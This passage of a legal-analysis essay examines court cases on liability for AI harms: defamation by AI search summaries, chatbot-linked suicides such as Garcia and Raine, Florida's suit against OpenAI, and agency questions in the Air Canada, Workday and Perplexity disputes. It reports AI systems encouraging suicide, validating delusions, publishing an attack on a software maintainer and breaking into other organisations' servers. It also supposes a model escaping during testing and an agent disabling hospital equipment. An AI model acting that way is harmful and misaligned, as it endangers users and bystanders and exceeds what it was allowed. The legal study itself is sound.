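A German court has already rejected the argument that users have been warned about AI errors. In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich, which had ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, considered false claims about several companies in Google's AI Overviews. These are the generated summaries that appear with search results. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that the court held Google "directly and primarily liable". PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the Overviews had combined material from several websites into an answer that none of them contained. Google argued that users could check the links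 and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor, reporting for DW, says the judges found that the summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable.

Unlike Cason, the Munich judges decided whose statement it was. Their task was simpler in one respect, because a German court can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding them at fault. The ruling is not final, and *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google will appeal.

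### Plaintiffs with better evidence

In *Walters*, the only person who read the AI's statement was sceptical of it, and the plaintiff suffered no damage. Other American plaintiffs say that people believed what the AI told them. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the customers said they had learned through Google that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales, but there was no such lawsuit.

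If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will need to prove only negligence, and it can point to customers who believed the claim and left. Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025, and the case then moved to federal court. Lambert reported that October that Wolf River's request to return it to state court was still pending, so the parties had spent months on which court should hear the case rather than on who was responsible.

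Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had generated claims that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August, so there was no ruling. In October he sued Google over 22 statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss that suit, so it can now proceed to the exchange of evidence.

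Google relied on *Walters* when it asked the court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, but Adams (2026) distinguished *Walters* on several grounds. Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while Adams had no evidence yet of which warnings Google's users saw. Starbuck also says he told Google about the problem in posts on X in 2023 and 2024, and then in two letters that its legal department received before any of the 22 statements appeared. That makes the case a test of Volokh's argument about notice, although Adams had not seen the letters and decided only that they might help Starbuck.

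As further evidence, Starbuck says Google's AI produced text stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built it to be biased against him. Google replied that his prompts had led the AI to produce it. Adams declined to rule out, at this stage, that the software could examine its own programming and report on it truthfully. She had to accept anything possible in Starbuck's favour, so her ruling is not a finding that models can do this.

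A company acts with actual malice only if the people responsible for the publication do, so the plaintiff has to prove what those people knew. This is difficult when no employee reads the text before it goes out. Adams found little case law on how the requirement applies to AI. She was unwilling to exclude the legal department from the people responsible, partly because creating and managing AI tools is a team effort. If courts eventually count the knowledge of anyone who received a complaint and could have passed it on, companies will find it much harder to argue that nobody there knew.

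Google argued that Starbuck had failed to identify who received the statements. It did not argue that someone else had made them, and it assumed for the sake of the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that point. This is the second American ruling to treat the company as the publisher without deciding that it was. The US Supreme Court said in *Webster v. Fall* (1925) that a point nobody raised and the court did not rule on sets no precedent. In practice, though, a judge who has read several opinions that assume the company is the publisher may see no reason to reopen the issue. That assumption could therefore become established before any court has argued for it, and it would favour victims more than the rule that blames whoever gave the last instruction.

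A federal court in Illinois has also let part of an AI defamation suit against Google go ahead. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, says Google's AI Overviews told people he was serving a life sentence for murder. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google argued ordinary users would not take the answers as fact because of its disclaimers. In September 2026 the judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says that he first complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised, but that an Overview was still calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" 16 months later.

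The argument that warnings prevent liability has spread to other cases, but Cason's ruling has been slower to gain authority. Google made the argument in Delaware and Illinois, and neither judge accepted it as a reason to dismiss the suit. Both could still accept it after seeing the evidence, as Cason did.

### Warnings and people who never saw them

A false statement usually harms someone other than the person who reads it, so a warning to the user reduces that harm only if the user acts on it. OpenAI had warned Riehl, not Walters, and the warnings protected Walters's reputation only because Riehl took them seriously. Wolf River's customers apparently did not doubt what they read.

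This problem arises even in defamation by AI agents. Yao describes a February 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly published an attack on a software maintainer on the open internet. The agent's operator may have agreed to terms of service that mentioned errors, but readers of the post had not. Cason's reasoning about a reader in Riehl's position would not help the developer in that case unless the post itself carried a clear warning.

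An AI system can cause physical harm without anyone reading its output. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients are in danger whatever anyone believes about the agent's reliability. A warning could still affect how a court divides the blame. If a company tells a hospital never to run its agent without supervision and the hospital does so anyway, the hospital's carelessness may reduce the company's share of the blame or, in an extreme case, remove it. The warning can also count against the company as evidence that it foresaw the danger.

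Some physical injuries also depend on someone believing a false statement, as defamation does. Suppose a model gives a nurse the wrong dose for a drug, and the nurse gives it to a patient without checking. The patient would sue for negligence or a defective product, not defamation. The developer could argue that a reasonable nurse would have heeded its warning that the model can be wrong. But a court could hold both the nurse and the developer liable, because it is foreseeable that busy people will rely on a tool that is usually right.

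### How much care is enough

Cason's reasoning about fault could apply more widely than her reasoning about warnings, because negligence is also the main claim available to people whom AI injures. A developer whose model helped someone build a weapon could quote her to argue that releasing a product is not negligent merely because the developer knows it can do harm, and could add that its precautions were the best in the industry. One problem with relying on industry standards, according to Eric Goldman's blog, is that OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet. If no leading company can reliably control some dangerous capability, the industry's normal practice may be to release models without that control.

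In ordinary negligence cases, following industry practice is evidence of care but is not conclusive. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Courts defer more to professions, and in most malpractice cases a doctor who does what competent doctors normally do is not negligent. The standard Cason applied to OpenAI, based on the normal skill of its profession, is closer to the one for doctors. A court hearing an injury claim would have to decide whether AI developers should get the same deference. It would have good reason to refuse, because medicine has licensing, training and a long record of which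 treatments work, while frontier AI development has much less of this.

The size of the possible harm also matters. American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. Suppose that delaying a release for more safety work would cost a developer $100 million and cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. The delay would avoid 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million, in expected losses, so skipping it would be negligent even if every competitor would have skipped it. A real court would struggle to estimate the probability, but the example shows why Cason's sensible refusal to treat every invented sentence as negligence does not imply that releasing a model with a known and dangerous capability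 is reasonable.

Cason's finding on fault also depended partly on the evidence before her. Walters presented no evidence of what a careful developer would have done and did not challenge OpenAI's expert. Plaintiffs in a catastrophe case would almost certainly call their own experts, and a judge could then reach a different result without disagreeing with anything Cason wrote.

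## Injury to users and Garcia v. Character Technologies

Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of people, some of them children, who had confided in a chatbot for months. Courts hearing these cases have to choose which law applies to a chatbot's words, and other judges may later apply the same law in cases about mass deaths. In the best-known ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a 14-year-old boy sue over a chatbot app as a defective product and left open whether the app's output was speech.

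### The claims over Sewell Setzer's death

Character.AI is an app where people chat with software that plays fictional or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted within a couple of months, mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found the phone and told the character that he could come home to her right then. The chatbot urged him to, and moments later he took his own life.

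Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, in her *Order* (2025). Florida typically requires physical contact for that claim, and Garcia had not been present during the conversations.

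The defendants also argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Florida law normally imposes that duty on those with custody of a person, such as hospitals, and Garcia conceded that nobody had custody of her son. But Florida also recognises a duty whenever someone's conduct creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and they can control that risk. Conway found that releasing the app to the public could meet this test, because Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the danger. This reasoning could apply even more easily to a company that released a dangerous AI agent, because a court would not have to extend a rule about suicide.

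### In what sense the app was a product

Strict product liability requires a product, and the defendants said Character.AI was a service. The rule that Florida's courts follow doesn't define "product" and only gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. Conway cited lawsuits that blamed deaths on video games, films and Dungeons & Dragons, all of which had failed on this point.

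Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it, but not insofar as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Some of Garcia's complaints were about design choices. She said the app didn't check ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users block indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She also complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which look more like expression, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

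That last step is questionable because almost anything a model writes is possible only because of some design choice. If such a choice were always enough, the exception for ideas would disappear. Hilbert cites the order as an example of a court treating an entire chatbot as a product, but Conway's wording is narrower. Hilbert more persuasively points out that courts have no clear way to separate product from speech when the words themselves cause the harm.

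Conway had little authority to draw on. One of the decisions she used came from a Florida trial court, in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver said that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. Another was a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, which ended before any judge adopted the recommendation. Neither bound her, so her use of them is an example of early rulings spreading by persuasion. But all of these cases are about apps and injuries, so they don't show a ruling spreading from a distant field such as copyright.

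### Google as supplier and participant

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. But Garcia alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had first built the underlying model as Google employees, and that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot of theirs because of safety concerns. They left and founded their company in 2021. Google later supplied the company with specialised computing. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and hired the founders back.

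Conway let Garcia pursue Google in two ways, one of them as the maker of a component. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it played a substantial role in integrating the part into a finished product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed the model itself and the computing power the app needed to run. Conway noted that it would not be enough for the founders to have used similar technology that Google had made public.

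The other was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its chatbots. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for helping terrorists who used it like everyone else. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

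If other courts agree, the developer of a base model could be liable for harm done through another company's app, while a firm that rents out standard servers probably wouldn't be. That could matter a great deal after a catastrophe, because a small deployer would soon run out of money. Sharkey cites the California Supreme Court's similar concern that a component maker may be the only company in the supply chain that an injured person can reach.

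### "Not prepared to hold"

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. They relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's words rather than on their own right to speak. Conway let them assert that right on the users' behalf, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of its young male customers. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that if the defendants weren't claiming to be publishers, it is hard to say what their First Amendment role was. An AI company has a reason to be vague about this, because claiming a chatbot's words as its own speech would make it harder to deny having published them in a defamation suit.

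Conway then considered whether the output was speech. She borrowed a distinction from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made. If the company uses a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", perhaps no person has chosen which message to exclude. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second example and wrote that, at that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech. She added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own.

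AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway got this part of the order wrong, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. But Conway had refused to end the case on free speech grounds before seeing any evidence. She had not ruled that the output wasn't speech, and the defendants could have raised the argument again.

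### How little the order settled

The same caution applies to the rest of the order. Garcia still had to prove that Google had supplied the model, and that the design was defective and had caused her son's death. The defendants could have asked for summary judgment after the sides exchanged evidence, and a jury could have rejected her account. After a final judgment, the losing side could have appealed. As FIRE explains, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit.

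The parties settled before any of this could happen. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 covered the company, both founders and Google. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The parties did not disclose the terms.

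Lawyers will still cite Conway's order in other courts, because few judges have written at length on these questions. The case settled, so no appeals court will review or overturn the order.

### A safer design or protected words

If a chatbot is a product, the dispute is mostly about whether the company could have made it safer. A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every copy has it. Sharkey explains that most courts now decide such claims by weighing a design's risks against its benefits. A stricter version of this test, in an influential 1998 restatement (a summary of the law written by scholars and judges), requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger and kept what was useful. For Character.AI, that could be the same app with an age check and a notice that its characters are software.

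In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company should have told people about a danger that wasn't obvious, and that the warning would have prevented the injury. In Florida, this claim fails if the plaintiff already knew of the danger or ignored existing warnings. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. In the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, the court relied on the warning the user had seen, but when the user is a child, the warning has to reach a parent.

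The best argument for product law is that it focuses on the company's decisions. Employees decided whether to check Setzer's age and how human the characters should seem, even though none of them chose the words he read. Hilbert cites a proposal by the scholars Austin and Levy that communication counts as speech only if the speaker knows what they said when they said it. A developer can't know this about a model's replies. A court can also require an age check without suppressing any idea.

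The best argument for treating chatbot output as protected speech is that users have an interest in receiving it, whoever or whatever wrote it. They ask chatbots about grief, politics, medicine and religion. If a jury could award damages for any answer it considered dangerous, companies would block far more than the dangerous ones, including conversations that might help someone in despair. Courts have protected books for similar reasons, even when the text was wrong and the injury was severe. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

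Even *Winter* does not rule out product law entirely, however. The court accepted that aeronautical charts can be products because pilots use them as tools, and it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too. Chatbots are harder to classify because one user may treat a chatbot as a tool and another may treat it as something like a novel.

Courts may be able to decide the easier claims without ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. An age check, a limit on how long a child can chat or an alert to a parent works the same way whatever the chatbot writes. A filter is much harder to separate from speech because, although it is part of the design, a jury can't decide whether it should have blocked a reply without judging the reply. A constitutional defence would matter most for claims of that kind, and Conway's order leaves open how to decide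 them.

### *Raine* and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged a step that might have alerted his family.

ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant rather than a role-play app, so OpenAI can more plausibly argue that it must be free to discuss difficult subjects. But the Raines have an unusually concrete alternative design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege OpenAI already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI also added some parental controls a month after the Raines sued.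 California lets plaintiffs in strict liability cases use later improvements as evidence, so the controls could help show that a safer design was feasible.

At the end of January 2026, a judge combined the case with other suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 suits in all and reports that the judge put them on hold until a trial judge took over. The court does not appear to have ruled since then on whether ChatGPT is a product or who was responsible for Raine's death.

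Coordination makes the first such ruling more important, because one judge will be answering the same legal questions for every family. That ruling could go either way. Conway's order mentions a California trial judge who considered Facebook more like a service than a product, and a federal judge in the same state who analysed social media platforms feature by feature and treated some functions as products. An appellate ruling would matter even more, because it could set the rule for a state where several leading AI developers are based. But OpenAI could also settle, as Character Technologies did.

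### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes Raine's death, other suicides and several killings, including a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and injured six. The state's claims differ from those of the families. It accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public safety.

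Both theories avoid some of the difficulties in *Garcia*. The deception claim is partly about OpenAI's own advertisements, which the state says promoted ChatGPT for uses such as managing one's health without disclosing that it makes mistakes. OpenAI is clearly responsible for its advertisements, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading ones. But a company can correct an advertisement without making its model any safer.

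The nuisance claim would suit a catastrophe better because it doesn't require a defective product or a victim who was a customer, but it is less certain to succeed. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it refused to extend nuisance law to making and selling a lawful product.

Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he decided which ChatGPT features to release. A company's officers can be liable for wrongs they personally take part in, but not merely because they run the company. *Garcia* offers little guidance on this. Conway gave Garcia time to look for evidence that the Florida court had jurisdiction over Shazeer and De Freitas, but did not rule on what they had done.

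Much of the case so far has been a dispute over which court should hear it. It moved to federal court, and a judge there sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). In the latest reported step, on 28 September, the attorney general asked for an order to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the request also cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into other organisations' servers. The state's arguments, which began with conversations with teenagers, now extend to autonomous hacking. If the judge grants the request, it will matter whether the reasons depend on the deaths, the break-ins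 or both.

### When a person acts after the conversation

In every death described so far, a person committed the final act. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, with exceptions for hospitals, jails and others who had custody of the person. They have been similarly reluctant to hold companies responsible for murders committed by others. OpenAI is relying on this reluctance in another suit over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

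OpenAI's position has some merit. Huge numbers of people ask about guns, crimes and historical atrocities for innocent reasons, and a company that reported all of them would itself do serious harm. New York's highest court also relied on causation when it ruled for social media companies in lawsuits over the Buffalo shooting.

But the Buffalo companies had shown the gunman other people's posts, while ChatGPT answered the Florida gunman's own questions. The attorney general alleges that he asked how many victims it would take to get national attention and when the student union was busiest. Taken together, such questions are a stronger warning than a person's taste in videos. Under American tort law, an intervening act also doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a jail that fails to watch a suicidal prisoner can't escape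 liability by arguing that the prisoner chose to die.

This principle means that the argument over causation is often about duty. If a reasonable company would have built ChatGPT to recognise a crisis and respond safely, a user's suicide is the harm that precaution was meant to prevent, so it makes little sense to say the suicide broke the chain of causation. If the company had no such duty, the user's act looks independent. Hilbert cites an estimate by OpenAI that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 people out of 900 million. So even if OpenAI didn't know which users were in danger, it can't say it didn't know that some were.

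The same numbers create a problem for plaintiffs. Among so many vulnerable people, some would have died even if they had never used a chatbot, so a family has to show that the conversations made a difference. Chat logs help because they are far more complete than the records of most human conversations, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### What product law could carry to larger harms

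Suppose a company sells an AI agent to a hospital, and the agent disables the hospital's equipment while pursuing a routine goal. If the patients' families brought a product liability claim, the company could hardly argue that the shutdown was an idea or an expression, or that someone else's deliberate act caused it, so both of the defences that complicate the chatbot cases would be weak.

They would be much stronger if a model explained to a terrorist how to make a weapon, because the output would be information and the terrorist's attack would come between the company and the deaths. Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas within it could therefore matter more after a misuse catastrophe than after an accident with an agent, even if the same model caused both.

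Victims may be able to sue even if they never used the product. Florida's supreme court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, and the person whom the Lyft driver hit was a bystander. One of the coordinated California suits will test this for chatbots. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing OpenAI, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. Failure-to-warn claims help bystanders less, since Adams, for example, could not have heeded a warning that only her son saw.

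Product liability law is harder to apply to models that a company hasn't sold. The restatement that Conway quoted defines a product as something "distributed commercially for use or consumption", and a model that exists only on its developer's computers doesn't fit that definition. If such a model escaped during internal testing, the victims would probably have to rely on negligence or on strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Product liability law would therefore be least useful against a developer's newest models, before they go on sale.

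Open weights fall somewhere in between. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, which some developers publish for anyone to download and alter. A free release can still be commercial if it promotes the developer's business, as a free sample does, but that is harder to argue for a university's model. The larger difficulty is that strict liability traditionally requires the product to reach the user without substantial change, and someone who downloads a model and trains away its safeguards has changed it substantially.

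Sharkey thinks developers could still be liable, relying on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers of bare equipment for ships could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, the developer of an image model might have to warn or build in safeguards once it learned that people were retraining the model to produce images of child abuse. But *DeVries* was a maritime case, and the duty applied only where the equipment needed the dangerous part to work. An open model works with its safeguards in place. Victims might do better to argue that the original design was defective because removing the safeguards was easy and foreseeable.

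Even when an AI system is clearly a product, victims could struggle to prove a design defect if they must identify a reasonable alternative design. A safer version of Character.AI is easy to propose, but there may be no known design for a very capable agent that keeps the capability and removes the danger. A victim could then lose because the whole industry had failed to solve the problem. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the product's risks outweighed its benefits, in which case the safer alternative might be to delay its release.

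## Software that acts for a company or a user

When an employee carelessly injures someone at work, the employer usually has to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is part of agency law, which covers legal agents and the principals they act for. None of the rulings in the three best-known disputes treated the software itself as a legal agent, although agency law seems an obvious way to decide who answers for AI agents, since they also do jobs for other people. A Canadian tribunal treated a chatbot as part of an airline's website, an American trial judge treated a software company as the legal agent of employers, and an American appeals court treated a shopping assistant as its user's tool.

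### A refund from Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket, but it also linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, though one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

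In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal, in its own words rather than the airline's, said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The argument would be odd even without a chatbot, because companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

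Rivers rejected the argument without using agency law. He held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone reasonably rely on a careless false statement and lose money as a result. Air Canada was itself careless because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, the judge expected the reader to doubt what ChatGPT had told him.

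The damages came to C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions do not bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on documents alone. Business Law Today says the ruling "is not a court decision" but describes it as a helpful reminder to companies.

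Sookman (2024) calls the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that companies had programmed in advance. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was using, so the decision may not have gone beyond that law at all. Rivers's reasoning applies equally well to a script and a language model, provided the software communicates with the company's customers on the company's own site. It is harder to apply to an agent that acts on someone else's site.

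### What employers delegated to Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's hiring software, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability.

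The federal laws Mobley relied on apply to employment agencies and employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Workday says it only supplies software, but in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California let the claim proceed on the basis that Workday could be its customers' agent. She held that a firm can be an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it something employers traditionally do themselves. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants and choosing who reached the interview stage.

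Most software companies would not count as agents under this test. Lin's example is an employer that sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had proposed a similar test, based on whether the employer gave the vendor significant authority to act on the employer's behalf. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* notes that Lin agreed with the commission's conclusion but did not mention its brief.

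Some of Lin's wording could mislead a later court. She wrote that the law does not distinguish between delegating a function to "an automated agent" and delegating it to a human, which sounds as if the program were the legal agent. But she concluded that Workday was the agent, because it allegedly used its tools to do part of the employers' hiring. Hilbert wrongly describes the case as holding a company that deployed AI liable as a principal. Workday is the alleged agent, and no court has yet found it liable.

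It matters whether the agent is the program or the company that designed it. If the program were the employer's agent, the employer would answer for it, and its designer might drop out of the case. Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. Lin reasoned that if the employer didn't know and the vendor couldn't be sued, apparently nobody would be liable.

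The ruling may not extend far beyond discrimination law, though. Agency law usually makes a principal liable for what its agent did, but Lin used it to bring the agent under statutes that cover only employers and employment agencies. Someone injured by a careless software company doesn't need this route, because ordinary tort law already holds agents liable for their own wrongs. Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The surviving claims concern practices that disproportionately exclude some groups, regardless of intent.

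In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too, which required meeting only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she let state-law claims go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

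Workday is now trying to break up the group. In filings of 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that each employer's own recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Lin agrees with Workday, vendors could still be legal agents, but few rejected applicants could afford to prove it. She has not yet decided whether Workday was anyone's agent.

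### Amazon and the shopping assistant

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to make the Assistant identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

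Amazon's customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, so the dispute seemed to be about whether the Assistant also needed Amazon's permission. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) suggested that it did. In that case, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a platform can shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and ordered it to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court soon put her order on hold.

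On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order without deciding whose permission counts. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that Amazon would probably lose before that question arose, because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers exchanged data only with the user's computer. The Assistant itself could not count as the one gaining access, because the statute punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. The statute is also a criminal law, so judges resolve real doubts about its meaning against liability. Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

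For now, the user's permission is enough to keep Perplexity from violating this statute. Amazon can still set conditions in its contracts with customers.

EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the ruling on the grounds that users operate the tool. Amazon's best reply is that Perplexity's servers determine each step, since a user who types "find me a kettle" doesn't decide which buttons to press. The ruling also depends heavily on how data travels between the computers. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and logged in from there, its machines would contact Amazon's directly, and a court might find that Perplexity had accessed them. The user would notice no difference, and Perplexity would have the same control over the agent's choices. Smith left open whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control.

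Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case so that the ruling would not "occupy the field" in an area with few precedents (Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026)). This argument is close to the lock-in hypothesis, but it comes from a company that had just lost. A software industry association backed Amazon, complaining of "profound uncertainty" over when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court.

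But later judges could find several reasons not to apply the opinion. Smith limited it to one statute, one website and the evidence so far, and declined to address whether Perplexity could avoid tort liability for the Assistant's actions. The opinion also shows that a court's assumption may not bind later judges if nobody argued the point. The court in *Power Ventures* had assumed "without discussion" that the company accessed Facebook's computers, and ten years later Smith treated the question as open. American judges in defamation cases have so far assumed that an AI company publishes what its model writes, and an appeals court could reopen that question just as easily.

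### Authority, scope and control

Agency law has separate tests for contracts and for injuries. A contract binds the principal if the legal agent had authority to make it. The principal can give that authority expressly, or by assigning a task that plainly requires it. An agent also has apparent authority when the principal's own behaviour leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal.

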